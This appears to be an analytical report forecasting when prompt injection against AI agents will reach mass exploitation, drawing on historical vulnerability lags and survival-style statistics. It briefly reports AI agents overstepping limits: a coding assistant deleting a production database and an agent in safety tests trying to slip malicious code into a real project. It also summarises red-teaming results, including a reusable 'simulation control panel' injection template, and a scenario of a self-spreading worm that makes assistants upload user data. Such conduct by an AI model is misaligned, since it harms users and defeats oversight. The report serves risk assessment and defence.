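OWASP publishes a round-up of AI security incidents every few months. It compiles the list from online sources and submissions to the project, and includes both real attacks and research (OWASP, 2025). The round-up for the second quarter of 2025 begins with a GPT-4.1 jailbreak, followed by a scam that used faked voices against banks. The one for 1 January to 11 April 2026 lists eight incidents, only one of which has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a flaw in a product. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains* names the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies as one of its most significant cases. The thieves used Claude and ChatGPT as tools and did not attack an agent.

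The round-ups help with finding cases but can't be used to measure a trend. OWASP describes the six entries for the second quarter of 2026 as "selected cases", so a fall from eight to six reflects only what the editors chose. OWASP also bases its 2026 ranking of risks on "thousands of real-world AI security incidents", hundreds of times as many as a round-up contains. These probably include many events without a victim or without an attacker. Help Net Security's article cites one event without an attacker from OWASP's report on agents, in which a coding assistant at the company Replit deleted a production database on its own in 2025.

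The AI Incident Database avoids the common error of counting each article about an attack as a separate attack. Its entry for Cline groups Khan's article, the company's own account and several analyses by security companies under one incident number. Counting articles would have given half a dozen attacks. But the database counts an incident that affected thousands of people the same as one that affected a single person, and volunteers can only submit what somebody has already published.

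Different databases of software flaws give the same event different numbers. The LiteLLM attack of March 2026 is listed as PYSEC-2026-2 in the open-source database OSV and under another number in Snyk's database. Adding up the entries in all the databases would count the attack at least twice.

CVE numbers work well for a flaw like Langflow's, which affects certain versions of a product and has a patch, but badly for most of what went wrong in the other cases. Cline had configured its own GitHub project carelessly, and Meta's tool ran only on Meta's servers, so customers had no faulty version to update in either case. The US list of known exploited vulnerabilities includes only flaws that have a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy, such as a patch. Langflow's flaw is on the list, but the general tendency of models to obey planted text has no such remedy, so an agent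 tricked by an email may never be listed. A count of agent software on this list would therefore show ordinary bugs and almost no prompt injection, even if criminals used both equally often.

The number of published flaws is also a poor guide to risk. Of the projects OWASP tracks, the workflow automation program n8n has 57 security advisories and Claude Code has 22, according to Help Net Security. Popular projects attract more researchers, and careful companies publish more of the flaws those researchers find.

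Honeypots, decoy systems that researchers set up to record attacks, have the same bias for a different reason. They record attackers who connect to them. Criminals who scan the internet for exposed Langflow servers will eventually find a decoy, just as Mirai's scans reached unused addresses. But an attacker who plants text in a document waits for an agent to read it, so a honeypot that only waits for connections will miss the attack. To record such attacks, researchers need decoy agents that browse, open email and copy code as real users do. Zscaler's test of 26 models was a small step in this direction, but Zscaler sent its agent to sites it already knew about. Even a large group of decoy agents would miss an attacker who writes only to one chosen company.

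Companies that filter the text going into models see more than a honeypot does. SmarterArticles reports that Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 per cent of all the prompts it observed. This is the steepest rise anyone has published, but an increase in attacks is not the only possible explanation. Filters make mistakes, as the false matches in Khodayari and colleagues' search showed, and Check Point's customers may have tested their own agents more or connected them to more outside text. The figure is some evidence that attempts are increasing, but it doesn't show how many succeed.

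### How incidents come to light

Most incidents are reported by people who gain from the publicity, such as researchers building a reputation and security companies selling products to prevent them. Other companies report because the law requires it. Meta's figures are public because it had to notify American states about the accounts. Without those filings, the only public evidence would be a video and some defaced profiles. Companies in Europe also have to report serious incidents to the authorities, in some cases within 24 hours or less, but those reports don't have to be made public. A small firm whose assistant leaks one customer's file may have no duty to tell anyone but the customer, and it has good reasons to keep quiet.

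The three largest cases of 2026 all came to light at least partly because the attackers were noisy. A thief who wanted only to read data would not have made the mistakes that helped expose them. The LiteLLM malware of March had a bug that made it start endless copies of itself, which FutureSearch thinks exposed it. Meta discovered the attack on its support agent after nearly seven weeks of stolen accounts, on the day instructions for the attack spread on Telegram. Cline's compromise came to light after somebody published a version of its software that visibly installed another program. The company had checked its past releases a week earlier and found nothing wrong, because the thief had not yet used the stolen token.

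Theft through planted text is particularly easy to miss. The agent uses its own account and its normal permissions, so in the logs, the theft looks like a user's assistant reading the user's files. The text may be gone by the time anyone looks, as with the issue title that was changed to "user error". If stolen passwords turn up later in another crime, investigators have little reason to suspect an email that an assistant summarised months before. First reports can also be wrong, even when the victim is open about the attack. LiteLLM warned that some of what it published during the October attack had proved inaccurate.

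Small thefts of this kind have therefore almost certainly happened more often than the records show. Herley argued that an attack on thousands of people is harder to hide, but the attack on Meta's support agent ran for nearly seven weeks before the company noticed it. An attack that began in November 2026 could likewise still be missing from the records in early December.

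## What set the length of the lags

By December 2026, indirect prompt injection had been public for three years and nine months without a known mass attack. When SQL injection had been public that long, the CardSystems theft was still about two years away. Word macro viruses had reached at least a third of the large North American sites in the NCSA's survey well before they had been public that long. How much we can infer about agents from the years without a known mass attack depends on which of these older weaknesses prompt injection resembles, and on what delayed attackers in each case.

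### All the cases in one table

A plus sign marks a class that has not reached scale, so its lag is a minimum.

| Vulnerability class | First written warning | First public demonstration | First malicious use | Exploitation at scale | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | December 1998 | December 1998 | September 2004 or earlier | January 2008 | 9.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | February 2000 | February 2000 | 2004 or earlier | October 2005 | 5.7 |
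| Office macros | 1989 | December 1994 | summer 1995 | early 1997 at the latest | 2.2 |
| Default passwords | 2009 | December 2010 | 2008 or 2009 | August 2016 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial examples | December 2013 | December 2013 | none known | not yet | 12.9+ |
| Rowhammer | June 2014 | June 2014 | none known | not yet | 12.4+ |
| Spectre and Meltdown | January 2018 | January 2018 | none known | not yet | 8.9+ |
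| AI agents (indirect prompt injection) | September 2022 | February 2023 | January 2026 | not yet | 3.8+ |

Two of these lags depend on debatable choices. For macros, the lag ends in early 1997, when the NCSA carried out its survey. Going by the sites' recollections, exploitation at scale came in mid-1996, which would cut the lag to about a year and a half. For default passwords, the table starts with Cui and Stolfo's scan because its date and results are better established than those of the 2008 hacker's guide. It ends with Mirai, the first such botnet with both a careful count of its devices and well-documented victims. That standard is stricter than the one used for cross-site scripting, where a harmless prank counts. Under the looser standard, the Carna botnet of 2012 would count too.

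Other reasonable choices give these ranges:

| Vulnerability class | Shortest lag | Longest lag |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 7.9 years, from the PacketStorm write-up | 9.0 years |
| Cross-site scripting | 5.7 years | 8.3 years, from the Hotmail demonstration to the MySpace login theft |
| Office macros | about 1 year, if Concept reached scale by the end of 1995 | about 8 years, from Highland's paper to the survey |
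| Default passwords | at most 2 years, from the scan to Carna | about 8 years, from the 2008 guide to Mirai |
| AI agents | 3.8+ years | 4.2+ years, from Goodside's direct injection |

The figure for SQL injection hardly changes, while those for macros and default passwords change several-fold. A difference of a year or two between classes therefore needs no explanation, but the larger gap between macro viruses and SQL injection does. Once somebody had written a working example, macro viruses took a year or two, while SQL injection took eight or nine years.

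The date of the first malicious use doesn't help much in predicting when exploitation at scale will follow. The lag between the two was less than two years for macros and cross-site scripting, more than three for SQL injection, and seven or eight for default passwords. The Cline attack of January 2026 could fit any of these patterns.

### Testing four explanations

Attackers might have been waiting for any of four conditions: enough exposed systems, a way to make money, cheap automation, or targets similar enough for one method to work on all of them. If a condition already held when somebody demonstrated the weakness, its absence can't explain the wait that followed.

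| Vulnerability class | Many exposed systems? | A way to make money? | Cheap automation? | Uniform targets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Cross-site scripting | no | no | partly | no |
| Default passwords | yes | partly | yes | yes |
| SQL injection | partly | no | no | no |

**The size of the exposed base** explains the lag best in the case of cross-site scripting, because worms had little room to spread before social networks like MySpace. David C explains SQL injection similarly, saying that attacks peaked around 2010, by which time SQL had become a core part of many websites. That may explain why the peak was so high, but not why the number of altered sites suddenly jumped to tens of thousands in January 2008. The explanation fails for default passwords, since Cui and Stolfo found more open devices in 2010 than Mirai held in September 2016. Spectre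 and Meltdown also show that a large base isn't enough to bring attacks, since nearly every computer was vulnerable to one or the other.

The lack of a way to profit delayed criminals but not attackers with other motives. If only attacks for profit count, the lag is 9.0 years for SQL injection, 5.7 for default passwords, at least 6.8 for cross-site scripting and more than 19 for macros, where the bank thefts began only in 2014. But as far as anyone knows, Samy and Concept's author did not want money, and they exploited cross-site scripting and macros at scale before criminals did. If Carna counts, someone with no interest in profit was first in three of the four cases.

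**Automation.** Every mass attack was automated, since nobody can reach thousands of victims by hand in a few months. Concept and Samy's worm copied themselves, so they needed little extra tooling. Criminals automated SQL injection once they wanted to reach a site's visitors instead of stealing its data, so automation probably came late because no criminal business had needed it before. Rowhammer and Spectre are the only cases where the attack itself seems too slow or too awkward to automate easily.

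**The uniformity of the targets** fits the order of the lags best. Word ran the same macro on every computer, and more than half of the open devices that Cui and Stolfo found accepted similar logins. Websites with SQL injection flaws had different tables, so attackers couldn't use the same command on all of them until they wrote one that looked up the tables in SQL Server's catalogue. Lotus 1-2-3 is the exception, because every copy was alike but there was no epidemic.

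Four completed cases are too few to choose between four explanations, and a fifth explanation would probably fit them just as well. The simplest account is that each lag lasted until one method worked on many targets and someone wanted something they all had. In 2008 attackers wanted websites' visitors, and in 2016 they wanted cameras' internet connections.

### How many agents can spend money or send email

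Agents of this kind reached ordinary consumers in large numbers only in autumn 2026. In September, Meta launched Muse, which can use other apps to send emails and make payments (Reuters, *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps*, 2026). By 21 October, more than 10 million people had used it (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

OpenAI's rival product, Dots, can browse the web, send email and buy things. It was available only with a $100 monthly subscription until 2 December, when OpenAI opened it to people paying $20 (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). It is also on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). There is no public figure for how many people use Dots. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million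 Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*), but that is only an upper limit on the number of Dots users, because many subscribers will never turn it on.

Muse already has enough users for an attack to reach two thousand victims, which would be one in 5,000 of the people who tried it in its first weeks. Users are exposed only if their agent reads text from strangers and they have connected an account worth robbing. Meta has the figures that would show how many users meet both conditions, but outsiders don't.

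For most of the 3.8 years without exploitation at scale, no consumer agent had both millions of users and a means of payment, just as MySpace did not exist when CERT published its advisory. Coding agents have been around longer, so that record is better evidence about them than about shopping assistants.

### What a thief could get from an agent

Agents now handle real money. Osmonbekov's article reports that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits because of demand for Muse, and that Meta plans to take a cut of the sales.

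Stealing that money directly is harder because, in the United States, ChatGPT's Wallet asks the user to approve each purchase (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). People who approve purchases every day may stop reading the requests, as Word users did with macro warnings, but a fraudulent purchase still needs a person's approval. However, Dots can also sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, and stealing the contents of a mailbox doesn't require a purchase.

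Criminals who take over agents would probably find buyers for the access. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response company. The median time between a break-in and the handover to a second criminal group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the group that breaks in now often installs the second group's software straight away. There was no such market for access gained through SQL injection in 1998.

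Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, so criminals have plenty of easier ways to break in. Those openings can change as defences improve. Email phishing fell to 6 per cent of intrusions in 2025, while phone calls by impostors rose to 11 per cent.

### How fast attackers exploit a single bug

Criminals have become very fast at exploiting individual bugs. Google's estimate of the average time to exploit fell from 63 days for 2018 to minus seven days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative figure means attacks typically began before the software's maker had released a patch.

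Two security companies report similar speeds. Rapid7 followed 43 serious bugs that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026, and the attacks began an average of three days after disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) reports that attackers tried 63 per cent of 332 exploited bugs within a week of publication. Langflow, the program for building agents, had another serious flaw in 2026. A guest article in VentureBeat says that the first attack came 20 hours after the flaw was disclosed, although nobody had published a working exploit.

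*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer lag. Across 1,656 bugs on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, the median time from publication to listing was 272 days, and 47 per cent took over a year. The government started the list only in November 2021 and added many older bugs to it, so some of these delays are long because the list started late. But the shorter figures are also biased, because studies of recent bugs can't include those that attackers will first exploit years from now.

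Faster work by attackers shortens the last stage of the lag, after they have decided that a weakness is worth their time. Programming did not take up all of the nine years before the SQL injection wave, so faster work does not mean that a whole class of weaknesses now goes from demonstration to mass attack in a week.

Software can also write the planted text. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack its other models. Its prompt injections succeeded substantially more often than those of human contestants on tasks from a public hacking contest. The paper notes that people may still think of new kinds of attack that the model would miss. Criminals don't seem to be using AI much for any purpose yet. Rapid7 found that AI played a practical part in 8 per cent of the threat reports it tracked.

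### How often planted text works

The contest gives the best public evidence on how well agents resist indirect prompt injections. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran it in late 2025 with government institutes and several AI companies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

Contestants saw an agent in the middle of a task and controlled one piece of what it would read next. In one scenario, a user had asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the contestant wrote the text of a marketing email in the inbox. To win, the contestant had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all the scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give no sign that anything was wrong.

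The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every model failed at least once, and even Opus 4.5 did so in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound, because contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Most of the models also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. But the rates also understate the danger in one way, because they count every failed experiment, while a criminal would discard the failures and send the best text to everybody. When the researchers reran a sample of successful attacks, at least half of those that had beaten a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again.

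Attack texts that succeeded on one model often worked on other companies' models too. The 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In one template, the attacker told the model that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Agents are therefore more alike as targets than the number of competing products suggests, although attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on strong ones.

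The leading models have improved since then. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that on Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent against Opus 5. None of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked on Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an outside benchmark of this kind. OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded up to nearly twice as often against earlier GPT-5 models as against later ones.

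Progress is uneven, though. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports 140 multi-step attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they used a browser, none of which worked. The same models, working as coding agents, obeyed some malicious "skills" (files that teach an agent how to do a job) up to 100 per cent of the time. Saban thinks developers have hardened their models mainly where researchers attack them most. However, the browser attacks were handwritten templates, and software that tunes the wording to a particular model might have done better.

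*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports less encouraging results. On average, 19.6 per cent of its attacks succeeded, and newer models were not always safer. GPT-5 failed twice as often as the later GPT-5.4, but the small GPT-5-Nano failed less often than either. The average includes several older models, so it is a poor guide to the best agents on sale today.

Most of these tests involve models in artificial settings. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a three-week contest with large prizes was under way in November. The contest targeted agents as companies sell them, so its results should be a better guide.

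### No equivalent of the parameterised query

David C argues that the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix will be found. Parameterised queries work because a database already treats commands and data differently. Buffer overflows have a comparable remedy, in which the processor labels each piece of memory with its purpose. A language model doesn't distinguish commands from data, so a remedy has no distinction to enforce. Blocking suspicious phrases doesn't help much either, because an attacker can always reword the attack.

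*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), an experiment from Amazon, suggests that the problem extends beyond planted commands to planted false claims. In one case an agent has to settle a dispute over damaged goods, and the order record allows a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence might simply tell the agent to pay $1,074.99, or it might state that company policy adds a repair allowance or that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. A defence that finds and removes injections cut the success rate of plain commands to 2.4 per cent, but false statements about the facts still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time.

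A parameterised query doesn't stop a customer from lying to a database, but a database doesn't choose actions based on the lie. An agent is useful because it reads a stranger's message and acts on what it learns, so attackers could still exploit it by lying even if instructions and data were perfectly separated.

The lack of a cure probably affects the date of a mass attack less than one might expect. SQL injection had a complete remedy from the start, but the mass attacks came anyway because developers hadn't used it. Macro attacks fell sharply after Microsoft changed a default setting, even though Word can still run macros. A partial defence is enough if it makes an attack fail too often to be worth the trouble. The lack of a cure matters more after the first wave. David C attributes the better defaults that made SQL injection rarer to a decade of break-ins, and developers of agents have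 no equally good default to adopt.

Better models could therefore postpone a mass attack even if they never become immune. The older classes of weakness lacked this advantage, because an unprotected website ran the injected command every time. An agent may ignore the command, and the odds change with each new model. But a small success rate may still be enough for attackers who send one message to a million agents.

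### One update for every user

Companies that run agents on their own servers can repair them for all users at once. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to cheaper models, and users did not have to install anything. Organisations that must patch their own software take a median of 87 days to fix flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Default passwords were worse still, because hardly any owners changed them.

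A fast repair limits how long an attack lasts, but the company first has to notice the attack. Samy's worm and Mirai both reached scale within a day, while Meta needed nearly seven weeks to notice the attack on its support agent. A new model may also stop the text that attackers were using without removing the tendency that the text exploited. Any text that defeats the update works against every agent that received it. People who run agents on their own computers, perhaps with an older model, may not get the update at all.

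Central repair probably helped keep profitable cross-site scripting worms rare, but it didn't prevent the pranks. Muse and Dots are in much the same position as MySpace was. A prank that spread through a few thousand mailboxes and ended the next day would count as exploitation at scale, and whoever wrote it wouldn't need to know how to make money from a hijacked agent.

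## Estimating the date for AI agents

The quickest estimate adds the lags from older cases to the date when prompt injection became public. This assumes that no attack on agents has reached scale yet. If the Instagram takeovers through Meta's support agent count as prompt injection, the date is spring 2026.

### Adding the older lags

Direct prompt injection has been public for 4.2 years, since September 2022, and indirect prompt injection since February 2023. The table shows when attacks on agents would reach scale if they took as long as each older class did.

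| Older class | Lag | Counting from September 2022 | Counting from February 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office macros | 2 years 2 months | November 2024 | April 2025 |
| Cross-site scripting | 5 years 8 months | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| Default passwords | 5 years 8 months | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| SQL injection | 9 years | September 2031 | February 2032 |

The date estimated from macros has passed without a mass attack. Two of the other dates fall in 2028, and the nine-year gap for SQL injection would put the attack in late 2031 or early 2032.

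These dates are less precise than they look because each is based on the lag for a single older weakness. Rowhammer can't go in the table because its lag hasn't ended. If agents follow the same pattern, the attack will come after early 2035 or never.

### A constant hazard rate

Doctors have the same difficulty measuring survival after an operation when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. Leaving those patients out, or assuming they all died on the last day, makes the operation look more dangerous than it is. The usual solution is to divide the number of deaths by the total number of years for which the doctors observed all the patients, including the survivors.

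The same calculation works for vulnerability classes:

1. Add the lags of the four exploited classes: 9.0 + 5.7 + 2.2 + 5.7 = 22.6 years.
2. Divide the four events by those years. The hazard rate is 4 ÷ 22.6, or 0.177 a year.
3. The chance of an event within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.177*t*). For two years this gives 30 per cent.
4. Add the years of the three censored cases: 12.9 + 12.4 + 8.9 = 34.2. There are still four events, but now in 56.8 years, so the rate falls to 0.070 a year and the two-year chance to 13 per cent.

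| Time from December 2026 | Exploited classes only | With the three censored cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16% | 7% |
| 2 years | 30% | 13% |
| 5 years | 59% | 30% |
| 10 years | 83% | 51% |

The chance of a mass attack reaches 50 per cent in late 2030 at the higher rate and in autumn 2036 at the lower rate.

AI agents are also a censored case, having gone 3.8 years without a mass attack. Including those years lowers the two-year figure only from 13 to 12 per cent. That record is also weak evidence about which rate is right, because the chance of no mass attack in that time was 51 per cent at the higher rate and 77 per cent at the lower one.

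### How uncertain the rate is

Because the estimate rests on only four events, it is very uncertain. The standard 95 per cent interval for a count of four is 1.1 to 10.2, so the true rate could easily be a quarter of the estimate or two and a half times as high. The two-year chance could be anywhere from 4 to 30 per cent if the censored cases are included, or from 9 to 60 per cent if they are not.

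The interval accounts only for random variation in the count, and the choice of cases matters at least as much. Adding ten forgotten weaknesses, each known for ten years and never exploited at scale, would lower the two-year figure to 5 per cent. Nobody has a complete list of known classes of weakness from which to draw a fair sample.

The formula also assumes a constant rate, so a weakness known for ten years is as likely to be exploited next year as one published yesterday. The four completed lags are closer together than a constant rate would normally produce, so the rate may rise after the first few years. An estimate that avoids this assumption uses only the six classes that were still unexploited at the age agents have now reached. Two of them, cross-site scripting and default passwords, were exploited at scale within the following two years, which gives an estimate of 33 per cent.

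That figure is fragile, because both classes reached scale only about a month before the two-year window closed. An eighteen-month window would give zero. If the Carna botnet is counted as the end of the lag for default passwords, only one of five remaining classes reached scale within the two-year window, or 20 per cent.

### Counting from adoption

All these calculations count from the date a weakness became public, but criminals may care only about how many victims they can reach. Consumer agents that can send email and spend money reached millions of people only in autumn 2026, so the relevant starting date may be just a few weeks ago.

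Restarting the clock for agents alone would move the two 2028 dates to May 2032. But the clocks for the older cases would have to restart too, and some of those lags would become much shorter. MySpace, for example, was about two years old when Samy released the worm. Two years from autumn 2026 is autumn 2028, close to the dates counted from discovery. This is only one case, and it is much harder to say when enough websites ran on databases or enough homes had cameras.

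The security writer Daniel Miessler puts great weight on adoption. *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* (Miessler, 2026) describes a scenario in which attackers spend months or years collecting email addresses and other places where an AI system might read a message. They wait until most people have AI reading their mail, which Miessler expects in late 2026 or early 2027. Then they send text that makes each assistant upload its user's data and forward the message to the user's contacts.

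Waiting would make sense for a government or a gang with no rivals, but less so for competing criminals. Anyone who waits may lose the opportunity to a less patient thief, whose attack would alert every AI company. The first large attack may therefore come well before adoption is complete, and be cruder than the one Miessler describes.

Hooked on Mnemonics' *Agentic AI Security*, a blog post from March 2026, compares agents with the computers that the Morris worm infected in 1988. That worm spread because the machines trusted one another, were connected, and would run what they received. The post argues that agents already meet these conditions but that there were not yet enough connected agents for a worm to spread widely. Muse and Dots have since added a great many agents, but an agent that reads its user's mail could spread a worm only if it can also write to other people without asking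 its user.

### O'Donnell's model of switching targets

A similar question arose when criminals were attacking Windows and largely ignoring Apple's Macs. *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (O'Donnell, 2008) used game theory to estimate how common Macs would have to become before criminals took an interest in them.

The model assumes that every Windows user runs antivirus software, that no Mac user does, and that all computers are worth the same to a criminal. Let *m* be the share of computers that are Macs and *d* the share of attacks that the antivirus software stops. An attack on Windows then succeeds on (1 − *m*)(1 − *d*) of all computers, and an attack on Macs succeeds on *m*. The two are equal when

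*m* = (1 − *d*) / (2 − *d*)

O'Donnell assumed that antivirus software stopped 80 per cent of new attacks. Criminals could then infect only one in five Windows computers, so Macs would become equally attractive once there was one Mac for every five Windows machines, or one computer in six (17 per cent).

The formula implies that better protection for Windows puts Mac users in more danger. If antivirus software stops 93 per cent of attacks, the threshold falls to 6.5 per cent.

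### What happened to the Macs

Criminals began targeting Macs earlier than the model predicted. Fake antivirus programs for Macs appeared in spring 2011, and in April 2012 the Flashback malware infected about 700,000 Macs. ;login:'s *Musings* (2012) puts the Mac's share at the time at about 11 per cent, well below the model's 17 per cent.

O'Donnell's explanation, as Andy Greenberg reports in a Forbes article copied on MacSurfer, was that antivirus software had improved. In a March 2012 test, the worst product detected 93.1 per cent of samples and the best detected 99.7 per cent. Greenberg used 93 per cent in the formula to get the 6.5 per cent threshold, which Apple had passed years before.

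This fix makes the threshold too low if we use the best product's protection rate of 99.7 per cent. The threshold would then be 0.3 per cent, and Macs would have been worth attacking when hardly anybody owned one. The test probably also overstated the protection, because criminals can check new malware against antivirus programs before releasing it, as the Heartland thieves did.

The market share is as uncertain as the detection rate. Kaspersky estimates in Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation* that Macs passed 5 per cent worldwide in 2011. Engadget (2011) cites February 2011 figures of 11.7 to 17.6 per cent for the United States, Canada and several European countries. Macs had therefore reached O'Donnell's original threshold in some countries but were far below it in others.

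Kaspersky's account adds causes that the model leaves out. Flashback used three known flaws in Java, and Apple, which distributed its own version of Java, was slow to fix them. Oracle patched one of the flaws in February 2012, and criminals were exploiting it by 10 March, but Apple did not release its patch until 3 April. Ready-made attack code for the flaws was also public. The operators seem to have made money by redirecting web searches to advertisements, which let them profit from ordinary computers without having to launder stolen bank money.

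Attackers did not move to Macs in large numbers afterwards either. The security analyst Rich Mogull, quoted in MacDailyNews' *As Apple's Mac market share surges, hackers take aim at OS X* (2015), said that all the malware ever seen for the Mac's operating system amounted to less than an hour's worth of Windows malware. A lack of tools may have been one reason. According to Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, criminals could buy Windows malware but mostly had to write their own for Macs. O'Donnell's model does not include this extra work.

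The model therefore predicted the date poorly and did not describe the years that followed. Its main idea still holds, since criminals reached hundreds of thousands of Macs long before Macs were common. A mass attack on a smaller target needs only one gang that finds it worthwhile, even if most criminals stay with the larger one.

### Applying the model to agents

For agents, the larger target is people. Criminals still deceive people because it works, according to Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. But agents, unlike the Macs in O'Donnell's model, have defences of their own. If *e* is the share of attacks on agents that fail, the threshold becomes

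*m* = (1 − *d*) / ((1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*))

Here *m* is the share of potential victims whom criminals can reach through an agent. The next table keeps O'Donnell's 80 per cent for *d*, only as an illustration, because nobody has a comparable figure for scams aimed at people.

| Attacks on agents that fail | Share at which agents become equally attractive |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% |
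| 97% | 87% |

The last row is close to the average result in Gray Swan's contest. The second row is closer to what criminals might expect if they use attack text they have already tested on a model that hasn't changed, judging by the contest's reruns of successful attacks. So the threshold depends heavily on whether criminals can keep reusing an attack before the company updates its model.

The threshold also depends on how much an attacker earns from each victim. If a hijacked agent brought in ten times as much as a deceived person, the threshold would fall from 87 per cent to 40 per cent. Muse's 10 million users are well under 1 per cent of the people online, so the world as a whole is not close to any of these thresholds. Some smaller groups may already have passed them, particularly software developers, many of whom use coding agents and hold passwords worth stealing.

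An early attack is more likely for AI agents than it was for Macs, because one email can carry both a false link for a person and hidden instructions for that person's assistant. A program written for Windows did not run on a Mac, so criminals had to choose which to target. A gang that already sends millions of phishing emails could add hidden instructions at almost no extra cost, even if people were still a better target than agents.

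### Published forecasts

The official forecasts give no dates by which they could be proved wrong, so they can't be scored. Google expects more and better attacks soon. David C, writing for the NCSC and quoted in The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*, warned that a wave of breaches like those caused by SQL injection may follow if developers don't design their applications with prompt injection in mind.

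In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Simon Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year, referring to the space shuttle lost in 1986 after NASA had grown used to taking risks. The worst version would be a worm that adds itself to the software packages its victims publish. Willison admitted that he had predicted a headline-grabbing attack about every six months, and that he had been wrong each time.

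This forecast expires at the end of December 2026 and is about to fail too. The Cline attack came closest to fulfilling it, but in May Willison (2026) described the disaster as something "we still haven't seen". In August Willison repeated the forecast and hoped to be proved wrong.

The repeated misses discredit the predictions less than they seem to. If the true chance of a mass attack were 10 per cent a year, someone who predicted one every January would be wrong nine times on average before being right, and neither the misses nor the eventual success would prove much.

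Some more specific forecasts came due at the end of 2025. Jagielski (2025), in *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, asked 22 researchers at a machine learning conference for the worst outcome of prompt injection they expected that year. About half named malicious code written by a coding agent, and about half named stolen data. The sceptics made the forecasts that are easiest to check:

- Yiming Zhang guessed that damage would stay below $10 million. No known case contradicts this.
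- Juliette Pluto expected no attack in the wild to make the news in two major publications. This also seems right, as Willison wrote that December of the absence of any headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.
- Javier Rando thought that criminals would find other attacks more profitable and less work. The incident records fit this, though they miss quiet thefts.

The sceptics predicted 2025 well. But the researchers who worried about coding agents were right about the kind of target, and the attack on Cline began only four weeks after the deadline in their forecast.

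In May 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus asked a related question, *When will an agentized LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023), about when somebody would first use an agent to do significant harm. The median forecast among 43 forecasters was May 2024, and they gave a 75 per cent chance of it happening by mid-January 2025. The forecast was probably too early, since the clearest cases of harm involving agents date from later in 2025 and from 2026, but that depends on how much harm counts as significant.

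The same site has also made a prediction that was too late. It gave June 2029 as the likely date for an AI system to gain unauthorised access to a system outside its own environment. In July 2026, during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. According to the institute's report, which Willison quotes, the agent briefly had access to an isolated machine on which an outsider was testing the code.

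Metaculus also gives an 11 per cent chance that a cyberattack on AI systems will cause a significant blackout in the United States before 2028. This is closer to the subject because the AI systems are the target, but an attack on a single power company would count. None of these questions is about when one method will compromise thousands of agents. The mixed record of these forecasts is a reason not to rely on any forecaster's date.

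### A working estimate

The rate based only on exploited classes is too high because it leaves out the classes that have not been exploited. The rate that includes the three censored cases could be too high or too low, and it does not account for the millions of people who began using agents this autumn. Choosing a rate therefore takes some judgement. The geometric mean of the two, 0.11 a year, gives about a 20 per cent chance of exploitation at scale by December 2028 and an even chance by early 2033.

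The two-year probability could reasonably be as low as 5 per cent or as high as 50. Someone who expects agents to spread quickly and defences to stall could defend the upper half of that range, while someone impressed by the latest models could defend the lower half. The estimate includes pranks, so an attack that makes money for criminals is less likely by any given date.

### Signs that should move the estimate

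Several developments should raise it:

- **Investigators find a few hundred victims of one planted text.** One method would then have worked on strangers' agents, and the attacker would mainly need to send it more widely. This should at least double the estimate.
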